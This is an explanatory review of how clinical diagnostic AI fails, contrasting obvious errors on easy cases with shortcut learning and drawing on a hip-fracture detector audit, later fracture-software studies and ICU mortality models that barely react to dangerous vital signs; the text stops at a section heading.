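# Errors of clinical AI on routine cases, and how they differ from shortcut learning

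## What ordinary cases, obvious errors and shortcuts are

Diagnostic AI systems estimate, from a medical image or a patient's record, whether the patient has a given disease. Most current ones use deep learning, in which an algorithm adjusts a large mathematical function until its outputs match the diagnoses in many past cases. Some of these systems are nearly as accurate as specialists on average, but they can still have two different problems that average accuracy may not reveal. A system may fail on a case that any clinician would call easy, as when a hip-fracture detector missed a plainly displaced break. It may also give the right answer for a bad reason, as when a pneumonia model relied on signs of which hospital had taken the X-ray.

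### From image to report

A diagnostic model produces a score, usually between 0 and 1. To turn that score into a report, someone has to set an operating point, the score above which the system reports disease. The eight patients in this table are invented.

| Patient | X-ray | Score | Report at 0.50 | Report at 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Displaced fracture | 0.95 | Fracture | Fracture |
| B | Displaced fracture | 0.80 | Fracture | Fracture |
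| C | Hairline fracture | 0.60 | Fracture | Fracture |
| D | Displaced fracture | 0.20 | No fracture | Fracture |
| E | No fracture | 0.70 | Fracture | Fracture |
| F | No fracture | 0.40 | No fracture | Fracture |
| G | No fracture | 0.10 | No fracture | No fracture |
| H | No fracture | 0.05 | No fracture | No fracture |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients whom the system flags. At an operating point of 0.50, it flags three of the four patients with fractures, so sensitivity is 75%. Specificity is the share of healthy patients whom it does not flag, which is also three of four, or 75%. Lowering the operating point to 0.15 makes the system flag patient D as well, which raises sensitivity to 100%, but it also causes a false alarm on patient F, which lowers specificity to 50%.

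The AUC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on the operating point. It is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one, so scoring by chance gives an AUC of 0.5. The table contains 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of one diseased and one healthy patient. A and B each score higher than all four healthy patients, C scores higher than three and D higher than two, which makes 13 of 16 pairs and an AUC of 0.81.

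None of these figures reflects that D's fracture is displaced and C's is a hairline. If the two patients swapped scores, sensitivity, specificity and AUC would stay the same, but the fracture missed at 0.50 would be C's instead of D's. A clinician might have missed C's too, but would find a miss on D's baffling.

To find out which kind of miss a real system makes, researchers have to review the cases it missed. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) does this for a commercial system that detects neck fractures on CT. On 328 patients, the system had a sensitivity of 90.3% (140 of 155), a specificity of 91.9% (159 of 173) and an AUC of 0.91. Of the 15 fractures it missed, nine showed no displacement and six showed displacement described as minimal. The first two radiologists had disagreed on seven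 of the 15 scans. The missed cases were therefore mostly hard ones. However, at least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, and the study excluded scans with orthopaedic hardware in the neck, which trauma radiologists see regularly.

### What makes a case ordinary

An ordinary case, or routine input, is one of a kind that clinicians see often and consider easy to interpret. An obvious error is a wrong output on a case that a competent clinician would almost never get wrong. Both definitions depend on clinicians' judgement, which has known limits. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes radiologists' reports as opinions reached by weighing evidence, and *Improving the Reliability of Peer Review Without a Gold Standard* points out that two experienced chest specialists may disagree about a lung nodule without either having made a mistake.

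Radiologists nonetheless grade one another's misses in much this way. On the RADPEER scale, a peer-review tool, a score of 1 means agreement with the earlier reader, 2 an understandable miss, and 3 a discrepancy that the reader should have caught. *Prevalence, features, and explanations of missed and misinterpreted pancreatic cancer on imaging* applied the scale to scans from before the cancer diagnosis. The reviewer who gave the scores already knew where the tumour was later found, which makes it easier to see. Agreement among several clinicians who read a case independently, without knowing the answer, is a more reliable sign that it was easy.

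How frequent a case is, how easy it is and how well the training data cover it are separate properties, so a frequent and easy case may still be poorly covered. Lung nodules, for example, are frequent but often not easy, as the disagreement among specialists suggests.

Specialists can often read a case that is both rare and poorly covered in an AI tool's training. One example is osteogenesis imperfecta, a genetic disorder that makes bones fragile and affects about one person in 10,000. Pauling, Laidlow-Singh and colleagues (2025), in *External validation of an artificial intelligence tool for fracture detection in children*, tested a commercial fracture detector on 336 X-ray images of children with the disorder. Its developer had used more than 600,000 radiographs but had not trained it specifically on patients with fragile bones. The detector missed 80 of 206 fractures, while seven radiologists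 with a special interest in children's imaging missed an average of 41. On one image, of an 11-year-old's thigh bone with a metal rod inside, almost all the radiologists found both healing fractures, but the detector marked only one. Because the radiologists also missed many fractures, many of these images were probably hard to read, and most of the detector's 80 misses would not count as obvious errors.

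The reverse gap occurs with harmless moles. Dermatologists see them constantly and dismiss most at a glance. But Castro, Walker and Glocker (2019) observe in *Causality matters in medical imaging* that a data set that takes its diagnoses from biopsies contains only lesions that somebody found suspicious enough to cut out. The plainest cases in the clinic are therefore the most likely to be missing from the training data.

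How easy a case is for people is a poor guide to how easy it is for software, partly because the two tend to fail in different ways. According to Liu, Glocker and colleagues (2022), in *The medical algorithmic audit*, 60–70% of human errors in medical imaging are failures of perception: the finding is subtle, the reader does not search the whole image, or seeing one abnormality makes the reader less likely to find a second. Software does not get tired when searching an image, but it tends to become unpredictable as cases differ more from its training data, and in complex medical data those cases are hard to identify. Liu and colleagues conclude that a system as accurate as a human reader should be expected to make different errors.

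Later evidence qualifies this. In *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026) showed six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, 190 skin images that all of the study's neural networks had misclassified and 80 that all had classified correctly. The dermatologists' agreement with the true diagnosis, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), was 0.61 on the images the networks got right and 0.08 on those they got wrong. The dermatologists also agreed less with one another on the misclassified images. Poor image quality explained part of the difficulty. So a good share of AI errors are probably on cases that humans also get wrong. However, the study could not have found many obvious errors, because it excluded every image that some networks got right and others got wrong. Mistakes peculiar to a single system would be among those images.

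### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

The current use of the word "shortcut" comes from *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020). The researchers trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but it did no better than guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other corners, because it had learned to use position instead of shape.

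At least three rules would have solved the original task: judging by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons were smaller. A test set drawn from the same source as the training set cannot distinguish between them. Geirhos and colleagues therefore classify decision rules by the data on which they work. Some rules fail even on the training data. Others fit the training data but fail on new examples from the same source, which is overfitting. A shortcut works on both and fails only when the data differ systematically, while the intended solution continues to work. They concede that which solution counts as intended depends on the observer, though people usually have firm expectations.

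Medical papers still use this definition. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis* (2025), for example, takes it from Geirhos and colleagues. Authors often use "shortcut" and "spurious correlation" interchangeably, but *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) makes a useful distinction between them. A spurious correlation is a link in the data between the diagnosis and a feature that is irrelevant to the intended task. A model has learned a shortcut only if it bases its decisions on such a link.

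Even a perfect correlation can be spurious under this definition. Some spurious correlations arise in clinical practice. For example, surgeons tend to ink the skin around lesions that worry them, so ink and melanoma occur together. Others arise only from how the dataset was assembled, for instance when one hospital supplies most of the diseased cases and another most of the healthy ones. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists features that medical models have exploited, including surgical skin markings, chest drains, the letters that mark left and right on an X-ray, the site of acquisition and the make of MRI scanner. It adds that some usable cues are invisible to people.

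Models do not always use a spurious correlation in their training data, but they tend to when the irrelevant feature is easier to learn than the disease, or less noisy. In *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, Müller and Berens (2026) found that models' reliance on the shortcut depended on how strongly the training data linked it to the disease. Their experiments included chest X-rays with the patient's sex as the misleading feature.

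### Distribution shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Castro and colleagues distinguish five types by which link changes in the chain between the patient's true anatomy (Z), the image (X) and the diagnosis or other label (Y). All five could occur when a fracture detector is moved from one hospital to another.

Under population shift, the mix of patients changes, for example in age or ethnicity, so P(Z) changes. A good model can in principle still perform well, provided its training data included the kinds of patient it is now used on.

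Prevalence shift is a change in how common the disease is, P(Y). Suppose the detector's sensitivity and specificity both stay at 75%. If the proportion of patients with a fracture drops from half to one in ten, the proportion of its alarms that are correct drops from 75% to 25%.

In acquisition shift, a different scanner, resolution or imaging protocol produces a different image of the same anatomy, so P(X|Z) changes. This may happen when a model developed on scans from a high-field research MRI machine is used in a clinic on scans from an older machine.

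Manifestation shift is a change in how the same disease appears in the body, P(Z|Y). For example, a fracture may look different in bone that has broken and healed many times.

Annotation shift, a change in P(Y|X), is a difference in what people count as the disease. The two fracture studies above differ in this way. Pauling and colleagues counted healing fractures as positive, and these made up 166 of their 206 fractures. Sung and colleagues counted fractures that were not acute as negative, and three of their detector's 14 false alarms were such fractures. A system that marks an old fracture would therefore be correct in the first study but raise a false alarm in the second.

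The types call for different remedies. Recalibrating a model's scores can often correct a prevalence shift, but *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) warns that this works only if nothing else has changed. A new scanner can alter the scores in much the same way as a change in the frequency of disease. Castro and colleagues see no clear solution for annotation shift other than relabelling cases.

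Shifts matter for shortcuts because a shortcut works only while its correlation holds, and that correlation often breaks at a new hospital. A drop in accuracy at a new site is therefore grounds for suspecting a shortcut, but it does not prove one. A model that uses only the bone in the image can also lose accuracy when a worse machine produces blurred images.

### Right and wrong outputs, sound and spurious bases

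"Obvious error" describes how a mistake looks to a clinician, while "shortcut" describes what a prediction is based on. A prediction can be right or wrong whether or not it relies on a shortcut.

| | Sound basis: features of the disease | Spurious basis: a shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| **Right output** | The system reports a fracture because the bone's outline is broken. | The system reports a melanoma because of surgical ink beside it, and the lesion is a melanoma. |
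| **Wrong output** | The system scores a hairline fracture just under the operating point because the film barely shows the line. | The system reports a melanoma because of surgical ink beside a harmless mole. |

Both ink examples come from the same rule. It gives correct answers as long as surgeons mark only cancers. When they also mark a mole that a dermatologist would dismiss at once, the rule produces a false alarm, which is an obvious error. A shortcut can therefore cause an obvious error, but such errors can also have other causes. For example, a detector might rely only on the bone and still miss a displaced fracture because its training data included few breaks of that shape.

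A prediction does not always fit one category, because a score can depend on both the lesion and the ink. *Beyond Classification* (2026) discusses image classifiers whose correct predictions may be only weakly tied to the region that contains the lesion.

Liu and colleagues define an algorithmic error as any inaccurate output, including one that departs from the system's expected performance or that could cause harm if nobody detects it in time. They also count a correct output as an error if it clearly comes from a flawed decision process, because such an output indicates a high risk of future errors and so deserves similar caution to a wrong one. They call errors that recur under particular conditions a failure mode.

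Under this definition, the ink rule is already in error when it correctly reports its first melanoma. That seems right for anyone responsible for safety, who would rather learn of the rule before it is applied to a harmless mole. The definition also makes errors harder to count. Comparing the report with the true diagnosis reveals a wrong output but not a flawed process behind a correct one, so meeting the definition's requirement of "clearly" takes another kind of evidence.

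## A hip-fracture detector that outscored radiologists and missed a displaced fracture

The hip-fracture detector had a higher AUC than five radiologists who read the same X-rays, but it missed a plainly displaced fracture. A team led from the University of Adelaide trained it, compared it with doctors and then examined its errors one by one. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022) reports the results, and Liu and colleagues use the detector as the worked example for their audit method.

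### The comparison with radiologists

The detector is a neural network that estimates from a frontal X-ray whether a hip is broken. The team trained it on 45,786 images of single hips, of which 4,861 (11%) showed a fracture. The Royal Adelaide Hospital took the X-rays between 2005 and 2015 on many different machines. The team excluded all 18,981 hips that contained metal from earlier surgery because they considered a fracture in such a hip a different kind of injury.

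The researchers set aside images of 4,577 hips for testing, all from emergency patients at the same hospital. Of these hips, 640 were fractured. Surgeons had operated on 91% of the fractures, and follow-up lasted at least six months, so the reference diagnoses are fairly reliable. The researchers then randomly selected 200 fractured and 200 unfractured hips from this set for a reader study, in which doctors and the model judged the same images.

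Five radiologists, three of them specialists in bones and joints, read the 400 images on diagnostic-quality monitors. Their combined AUC was 0.969 (95% confidence interval 0.960 to 0.978), and the model's was 0.994 (0.988 to 0.999). At an operating point of 0.62, which the team had chosen on separate data, the model had a sensitivity of 95.5% and a specificity of 99.5%. No doctor exceeded 94.5% sensitivity or 97.5% specificity. Eight other clinicians read the images on the lower-resolution monitors typical of hospital wards. The three radiologists among them had an AUC of 0.943, and the five non-radiologists had 0.902.

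The size of the model's lead depends on how the readers' uncertain answers are counted. Readers could answer "definitely fracture", "likely fracture", "likely not a fracture" or "no fracture", and both middle answers included a request for further imaging. The main analysis counted only "definitely fracture" as positive, because the researchers wanted to know whether the model could make further imaging unnecessary. When they also counted "likely fracture" as positive, the readers' AUC rose to 0.985, with an interval of 0.958 to 1.000 that includes the model's result. The readers also had no clinical information about the patients, which they would have in practice.

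The model was wrong on 10 of the 400 hips. It missed nine fractures and raised one false alarm. (The paper's text calls the tenth error a false negative too, but a specificity of 99.5% means that it was a false alarm.)

### How the audit worked

Liu and colleagues adapted their audit from a framework that Raji and colleagues proposed in 2020 for AI in general. In the first stage, scoping, auditors write down what the system is for and what good it should do. The hip detector was meant to find fractures at the top of the thigh bone, so that staff could admit the patient under the orthopaedic team and order further imaging if necessary. The expected benefits included faster surgery and fewer unnecessary scans. Auditors also name any outcome so serious that it should never happen, as hospitals do with operations on the wrong limb.

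In the next step, mapping, the auditors follow the image from the X-ray machine to the report and on to the patient's treatment, asking at each point what could fail and what would happen if it did. Engineers call this failure mode and effects analysis. The hip system, for example, has to identify hips with metal implants and exclude them before it looks for fractures. If it failed to exclude one, the detector would analyse a kind of image that was absent from its training data.

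Each possible failure receives a risk priority number, which normally combines scores for how severe the effects would be, how often it is likely to occur and how well existing checks would catch it in time. The Adelaide audit scored severity from 1 (no injury and no treatment needed) to 4 (possible injury or death, and an extreme loss of trust). It scored occurrence from 1 (at most once in six months) to 4 (several times a day). The audit left out the detection score because staff could not easily have caught most of the failures, so nearly all would have scored the same.

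If auditors multiply the two scores, as engineers usually do, a potentially fatal failure that happens twice a year (4 × 1 = 4) gets the same result as a harmless one that happens several times a day (1 × 4 = 4). Ties like this are a good reason to heed Liu and colleagues' warning that the number does not measure safety and that no cut-off can define an acceptable risk. The number only helps auditors decide what to examine first.

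The auditors then collect materials including test data, design documents, earlier evaluations and, if possible, the model itself. The Adelaide auditor had all of these, but outside auditors rarely do, because developers protect their models as intellectual property. Liu and colleagues argue that auditors can get most of the same benefit by submitting new images and seeing the model's outputs. They consider access to the complete training data a low priority, because an overfitted model makes few errors on it.

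Testing comes next, and Liu and colleagues recommend several methods. In exploratory error analysis, an expert reviews every wrong output for features the errors share and for surprising individual errors. In subgroup testing, the auditors measure performance separately in groups defined by patient characteristics, such as age, or by clinical knowledge, such as how far a fracture is displaced. These groups are often too small for firm conclusions. In adversarial testing, the auditors alter the input or seek out the most difficult cases to see when the system fails. The Adelaide paper reports error analysis and subgroup tests but no adversarial tests.

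In the final step, reflection, the auditors decide what to do about the risks. Developers can retrain the model, change its operating point or narrow its intended use. Hospitals can add human checks, avoid using the model for certain patients or withdraw it. They can also agree in advance to switch it off if its performance falls below a set level.

### What the error review found

The study's lead author, a radiologist, reviewed all ten errors. Several were on hips with a bone or joint abnormality other than a fracture. The team then searched all 400 images for such hips and found six. Each had either Paget's disease, which leaves bone enlarged and misshapen, or a severe deformity of the ball of the joint. The model was wrong on three of the six.

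| Type of hip | Missed fractures | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Abnormal bone or joint (six hips) | 2 | 1 |
| Highly displaced fracture | 1 | 0 |
| All others | 6 | 0 |
| **Total** | **9** | **1** |

The error rate was therefore 50% in the abnormal hips and 2.5% in the whole set. With only six abnormal hips, the exact 95% confidence interval for the 50% runs from about 12% to 88%, but even the lower end is well above 2.5%. If the ten errors had been distributed at random among the 400 hips, the probability of three or more in a given group of six would be about 2 in 10,000.

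However, neither calculation has its usual meaning, because the radiologist noticed the pattern only after seeing the errors. Any ten images share many features, some by chance. Liu and colleagues say that such a finding needs confirmation in a larger sample. If further monitoring confirmed the problem, one option would be to exclude deformed hips from the system's intended use. They caution that such exclusions could leave some groups of patients with worse care.

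The displaced fracture did not belong to any group. The Lancet Digital Health's *Holding artificial intelligence to account* (2022) quotes the lead author as saying that even a lay person would recognise the image as completely abnormal. The detector may have made other obvious errors, since Liu and colleagues use the two misses from the abnormal group to illustrate the failure to see an "extremely obvious fracture". All these descriptions come from people who knew the diagnosis, unlike the 13 clinicians in the reader study.

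The lead author says in the University of Adelaide's *Algorithmic audit for safer medical AI systems* (2022) that the risks "were only detected via audit". Only the audit's review of individual errors revealed the missed displaced fracture, because its subgroup tests showed nothing wrong.

### Why the subgroup tests looked perfect

Before the error review, the radiologist had sorted the 200 fractures by how far the broken pieces had moved.

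| Displacement | Fractures | Model's AUC | Radiologists' AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtle (little or no step in the bone's edge) | 9 | 0.964 | 0.982 |
| Mild (up to the thickness of the bone's hard outer layer) | 61 | 0.998 | 0.969 |
| Moderate (up to half the bone's width) | 56 | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Severe (more than half the bone's width) | 74 | 1.000 | 0.946 |

The model's AUC makes it appear faultless on the most displaced fractures, although it missed one. This is possible because AUC depends only on the order of the scores. For the severe group, the calculation compares each of the 74 fractures with each healthy hip, presumably all 200, which makes 14,800 pairs.

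Suppose the missed fracture belonged to this group and scored 0.40. The system would report no fracture, because 0.40 is below the operating point of 0.62. But if almost all the healthy hips scored below 0.40, the fracture would still have the higher score in almost all of its 200 pairs. It must have had the lower score in at least one, because the healthy hip that caused the false alarm scored above 0.62. One such pair in 14,800 gives an AUC of 0.99993, which rounds to 1.000. Even with seven, the AUC would round to 1.000.

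A sensitivity figure would have shown that there was a miss, but not how strange it was. If it was the only miss among the severely displaced fractures, sensitivity for that group was 73 of 74, or 98.6%, which most people would consider excellent. The subgroup results in the table also may not be a reliable guide to difficulty, because the radiologists' AUC was lower for severely displaced fractures than for subtle ones, the reverse of what one would expect.

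### The same model at Stanford

The same property of AUC explains how the model could miss many more fractures at another hospital while its AUC hardly changed. The team tested it, without retraining, on 81 hips from Stanford University Medical Center in California, 40 of them fractured. The AUC was 0.980 (0.931 to 1.000), not significantly different from the Adelaide result. At the operating point of 0.62, however, the model found only 30 of the 40 fractures, a sensitivity of 75.0% compared with 95.5% in Adelaide. Specificity was 100%. The exact 95% interval for the Stanford sensitivity is about 59% to 87%, entirely below the Adelaide interval of 91.8% to 97.9%, so the drop is unlikely to be due to chance.

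The Stanford fractures still mostly scored higher than the healthy hips, but many now scored below the operating point of 0.62. Squaring every score would have a similar effect. The order, and therefore the AUC, would stay the same, but a fracture's score of 0.70 would become 0.49 and the system would miss it. The actual change was much larger, and the researchers had to lower the operating point to 0.0001 to get sensitivity back above 95%. At that value, sensitivity was 97.4% and specificity was 87.8%. They chose it using the same 81 hips on which they measured these results, so it might do less well on new patients.

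Oakden-Rayner and colleagues judged the system clinically unusable at Stanford with its original operating point. A hospital in that position would need its own cases with known diagnoses to find a new one.

The researchers did not establish why the scores had changed. In *Closing the implementation gap in pre-deployment medical AI study design*, a doctoral thesis that includes an earlier version of the paper, Oakden-Rayner (2022) admits to having no "reasonable explanation". The squaring example shows that a model's sensitivity at a fixed operating point can change greatly even when its AUC holds up, although the thesis suggests that it should stay fairly stable. Different X-ray equipment or image processing (an acquisition shift) could have lowered the scores, as could a different mix of fractures. Details of the machines used at Adelaide would have helped to decide between these explanations,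 but the researchers did not have them.

The Stanford result is some evidence against a shortcut, because a model that relied mainly on something specific to the Adelaide hospital should have ranked the Stanford hips poorly. But the Stanford test included only 81 hips, and it could not have revealed a misleading cue that both hospitals shared. Another hip-fracture model, from Mount Sinai in New York, did rely heavily on details of the patient and the hospital's procedures.

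A model can also become worse at ranking cases at a new hospital. *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model* (2026) describes a system trained on images from Chongqing, China, that sorts fractures of the neck of the thigh bone into four grades. Its mean AUC fell from 0.958 on internal test data to 0.748 on external data, a loss that moving the operating point would not repair.

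### A possible explanation for the displaced fracture

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues offer a tentative explanation for the missed displaced fracture. On a frontal X-ray of a normal hip, the inner edge of the thigh bone's neck and the underside of the pubic bone form a smooth curve. Radiologists call this curve Shenton's line and treat a break in it as a sign of fracture.

The team examined saliency maps, image overlays meant to show which regions influenced the model's output. The maps tended to highlight the inner edge of the neck, which is part of Shenton's line. They often did not highlight a break in the outer edge, even when the model correctly reported a fracture. In the missed case, the outer edge was clearly broken, but the displaced pieces were positioned so that a viewer could still trace a plausible intact curve. This false Shenton's line may have led the model to classify the hip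 as healthy.

The paper acknowledges that little can be learned from a single error, and the thesis calls the idea speculative. Other features in the image could have lowered its score instead. The saliency maps cannot show which feature did, because they are an unreliable guide to what a model uses. A proper test would compare how often the model misses displaced fractures with and without a false curve. Researchers could also edit only the curve in an X-ray and see whether the score changed.

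Even if the explanation is right, the error did not come from a shortcut, because a break in Shenton's line is a real effect of the fracture and radiologists look for it too. The model would have given this sign too much weight and the broken outer edge too little. The errors on abnormal hips can also be explained without a shortcut, because Paget's disease changes the appearance of the bone and the training data may have included few examples of it.

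### What so few errors can prove

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues anticipated the objection that an audit based on one person's judgement and a few cases is statistically unreliable. They replied that the audit is meant to discover possible sources of poor performance, not to demonstrate a statistically robust effect.

One missed displaced fracture shows that the model can miss one, but not how often it does. One miss among 200 fractures is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 36, and the difference between those rates would matter to a hospital.

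The team could have narrowed that range with data it already had. On the full test set of 4,577 hips, the model's sensitivity was 94.5%, so it missed about 35 of the 640 fractures. The published error review covers only the nine from the reader study. Reviewing the others would have shown whether the displaced fracture was an isolated case.

### Fracture systems evaluated in 2025 and 2026

Later evaluations of fracture software mostly describe misses on difficult cases. *From subtle breaks to missed diagnoses* (Al Hajaj, Soliman and colleagues, 2026) compared a commercial detector called RBfracture with radiologists' reports on 2,054 limb X-ray examinations of patients who came to the emergency department of Kettering General Hospital in England in early 2024. The software missed 54 of 563 fractures (9.6%), and the researchers attributed 50 of those misses (92.6%) to subtle or minimally displaced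 fractures. Most misses were in the wrist and hand, with fewer in large bones such as the thigh bone, where fractures tend to be easier to see. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* (2025) found a similar miss rate for RBfracture, which missed 53 of 413 abnormal emergency X-rays, while a rival product, BoneView, missed 44.

The Kettering results suggest that obvious misses are rare, but the study was not well designed to find them. The researchers sorted the errors into predefined groups. None of the four groups they report is for plainly displaced fractures, so an obvious miss would not have fit naturally into any of them. The sample was also small for an error this rare. If RBfracture missed highly displaced fractures at the Adelaide rate of one per 200 fractures, it would be expected to miss about three at Kettering, with about a 6%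 chance of missing none.

Some of the false alarms may be obvious errors. RBfracture raised 58 at Kettering, and the researchers attributed 53 of them to growth plates, joint wear or artificial joints. Growth plates are the bands of cartilage from which children's bones grow, so they appear on every young child's X-ray. *Improving pediatric hip fracture detection using deep learning* (2026) also describes a model that labelled normal growth plates as fractures, with scores above 0.73. However, a junior radiologist and an emergency physician in the same study also mistook normal features of growing bone for fractures, so some of these false alarms may not count as obvious errors.

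*Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures* (Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues, 2026) is the closest recent counterpart to the Adelaide study. It tested a commercial system, Milvue SmartUrgences, on 539 emergency patients aged 60 or over. The system answers "yes" for scores above 0.90, "doubt" for scores between 0.10 and 0.90, and "no" for lower scores. It answered "doubt" for 52 patients, two of whom had a fracture. Among the other 487, it missed 5 of 191 fractures and raised 40 false alarms, a sensitivity of 97.4% and a specificity of 86.5%. Of these patients, 111 had implants in the hip, a group the Adelaide team had excluded.

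Some of the five missed fractures were probably hard to see, since doctors had ordered an MRI or CT scan after the X-ray. Christensen and colleagues conclude that the software appears most reliable on clearly visible fractures, but their subgroups separate fractures by location, not displacement, so the results are not a direct test of that conclusion. A "doubt" category could catch an obvious fracture that receives a middling score, but it would probably not have been enough for the Adelaide model at Stanford, where the researchers had to lower the threshold to 0.0001.

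Software can also do very well on fractures that people find difficult. *Artificial intelligence‐based diagnosis of non‐displaced femoral neck fractures* (2026) reports that an AI system missed 2 of 197 such fractures and classed six as doubtful, while radiologists missed 15 and were doubtful about 22. The system was not the Adelaide model, but the two results together suggest that displacement affects software's accuracy less than people's.

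General-purpose AI models appear to be much less reliable. *Multimodal Large Language Model for Fracture Detection in Emergency Orthopedic Trauma* (2026) tested a model that accepts both text and images on 1,136 cases. The model reported no significant acute fracture in 568 cases, but a specialist found a fracture in 184 of those. Among the missed fractures that surgeons later operated on, the most common were breaks just above the elbow in children and in the neck of the thigh bone in adults. Some of these were probably obvious, but the need for surgery does not prove it, because surgeons also operate on thigh bone neck fractures that are barely displaced.

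Agreement between readers may reveal easy cases that a count based on displacement would leave out. In the neck-fracture study by Sung and colleagues, 8 of the system's 15 misses were on scans where the first two radiologists had agreed, although none of the fractures was more than minimally displaced. On the 25 scans where the two radiologists disagreed, the system was right 15 times and the radiologists 12 and 13 times.

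## Mortality models that did not react to dangerous vital signs

An error review like the one in Adelaide can find an obvious error only if the test set happens to include a suitable patient, but researchers can also construct obvious cases. For *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (2025), Pias, Afrose and colleagues took records of stable intensive-care patients and changed vital signs, such as breathing rate or blood pressure, to life-threatening values. They then checked whether models that predict death in hospital gave a higher risk. The predicted risk often hardly changed. Virginia Tech's announcement of the study, *Machine learning models fail to detect key health deteriorations*, calls the constructed records "test patients".

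### The models and the test patients

The researchers tested standard research models, not commercial products. They trained the models on two public databases. MIMIC-III had 21,139 intensive-care stays from a Boston hospital, of which 13.2% ended in death, and eICU had 30,681 stays from several hospitals, of which 11.5% ended in death. Each model received 17 measurements from the patient's first 48 hours and estimated the risk of death.

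The study focused mostly on three models. Logistic regression adds up weighted summary statistics, such as the mean and maximum of each vital sign. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads the record hour by hour and carries information forward. A channel-wise LSTM processes each measurement separately before combining them. A score above 0.22 counts as high risk in the study's charts.

Most test patients were based on five real patients who had survived and whose vital signs the researchers considered healthy. To alter one vital sign, the researchers went through its range one unit at a time. At each step, they generated 48 hourly readings that varied around the chosen value, without changing the rest of the record. Other test patients had two or six altered vital signs. Two doctors, both co-authors, estimated the risk of death for 18 of the 177,507 test patients. The researchers labelled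 the rest according to published danger ranges.

The researchers made 12 of the test patients by gradient ascent. The gradient measures how much the model's error would change if each reading changed slightly. Because the starting patient had survived, a larger error meant a higher predicted risk of death. They moved the readings a small step in the direction that increased the error, recalculated the gradient and repeated this, in one case 218 times. This produced a record that gradually got worse.

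Pias's doctoral dissertation, *Methodologies for Systematic Evaluation and Targeted Mitigation of Deficiencies* (2025), lists three attempts with the method that changed only the blood oxygen level. The level reached 0%, but none of the three trained copies of the LSTM predicted a risk of death above 0.15.

### One patient, step by step

One of the five starting patients took about 15 breaths per minute, had a heart rate of 74 and an oxygen level of 97%, and was fully conscious. Suppose only the breathing rate changes and stays at the new value for 48 hours.

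| Breaths per minute | Risk a clinician might expect | Flat response |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| 24 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 30 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| 42 | 0.75 | 0.05 |
| 60 | 0.90 | 0.05 |

Two of the scores come from the study, and the rest are illustrative. For another patient, whose breathing rate rose from about 20 to 42 breaths per minute, the doctors estimated risks of 0.90 and 0.60, an average of 0.75. The channel-wise LSTM's mean score for abnormally fast breathing was 0.05. The expected risk crosses the operating point of 0.22 between 24 and 30 breaths per minute. The model's score stays flat below that point, so it would raise no alarm however fast the patient breathed.

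Changing several vital signs did not always make the models react. One test patient had a systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two usual figures) of 52, a heart rate of 21 and an oxygen level of 34%. The doctors estimated the risk of death at 0.75 and 0.95, while the LSTM estimated it at 0.08.

### Results by vital sign

Pias gives each model's accuracy on sets of test patients with one altered vital sign. These sets also include normal values, so a model that never raised an alarm would still be right some of the time. The second column gives an estimate of that model's accuracy, based on the study's danger ranges.

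| Altered vital sign | Never raising an alarm | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breathing rate | 13% | 65% | 13% | 59% |
| Temperature | 23% | 59% | 23% | 46% |
| Systolic blood pressure | 25% | 35% | 30% | 25% |
| Oxygen level | 11% | 11% | 11% | 39% |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 24% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Glucose | about 33% | 34% | 34% | 34% |

The channel-wise LSTM therefore seems to have flagged only some abnormal systolic pressures. None of the three models appears to have flagged any dangerous glucose levels or diastolic pressures. Their average accuracies of 38%, 22% and 38% overstate how well they performed.

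For most vital signs, both very low and very high values are dangerous, so a plot of risk against the vital sign should be U-shaped. Logistic regression cannot produce that shape, because each summary statistic has one fixed weight that moves the risk in only one direction. When Pias and colleagues raised six vital signs to dangerous levels at once, the logistic regression's predicted risk fell in every case. The channel-wise LSTM, which did worst when a single vital sign changed, did best when all six changed together. It correctly classified 98% of the test patients with six dangerously low values and 40% of those with six dangerously high ones.

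More advanced models also failed to react to some dangerous vital signs. A transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produced the U shape for systolic pressure but missed very slow breathing and high fever. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, reacted to most vital signs but not to very fast breathing.

On the 12 gradually worsening records, the LSTM raised an alarm for eight and the other two models for four each. The LSTM's result overstates its performance, because the researchers had used its own gradients to construct the records. Its average score over three trained copies was also 0.20 or lower for all 12, while the doctors' average estimates ranged from 0.35 to 0.93.

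The researchers charted the outputs of 16 of the LSTM's internal units as one vital sign changed, to see where the model lost the information. In these neural activation maps, the outputs changed sharply between 34 and 36 °C and at around 40 breaths per minute, but hardly at all with glucose or diastolic pressure. The signal of a dangerous glucose level was therefore already weak before the model calculated its final score. Lowering the operating point restored the Adelaide hip detector's sensitivity at Stanford, but it would do little for a model whose score barely changes when a vital sign becomes dangerous.

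### The figure of 66%

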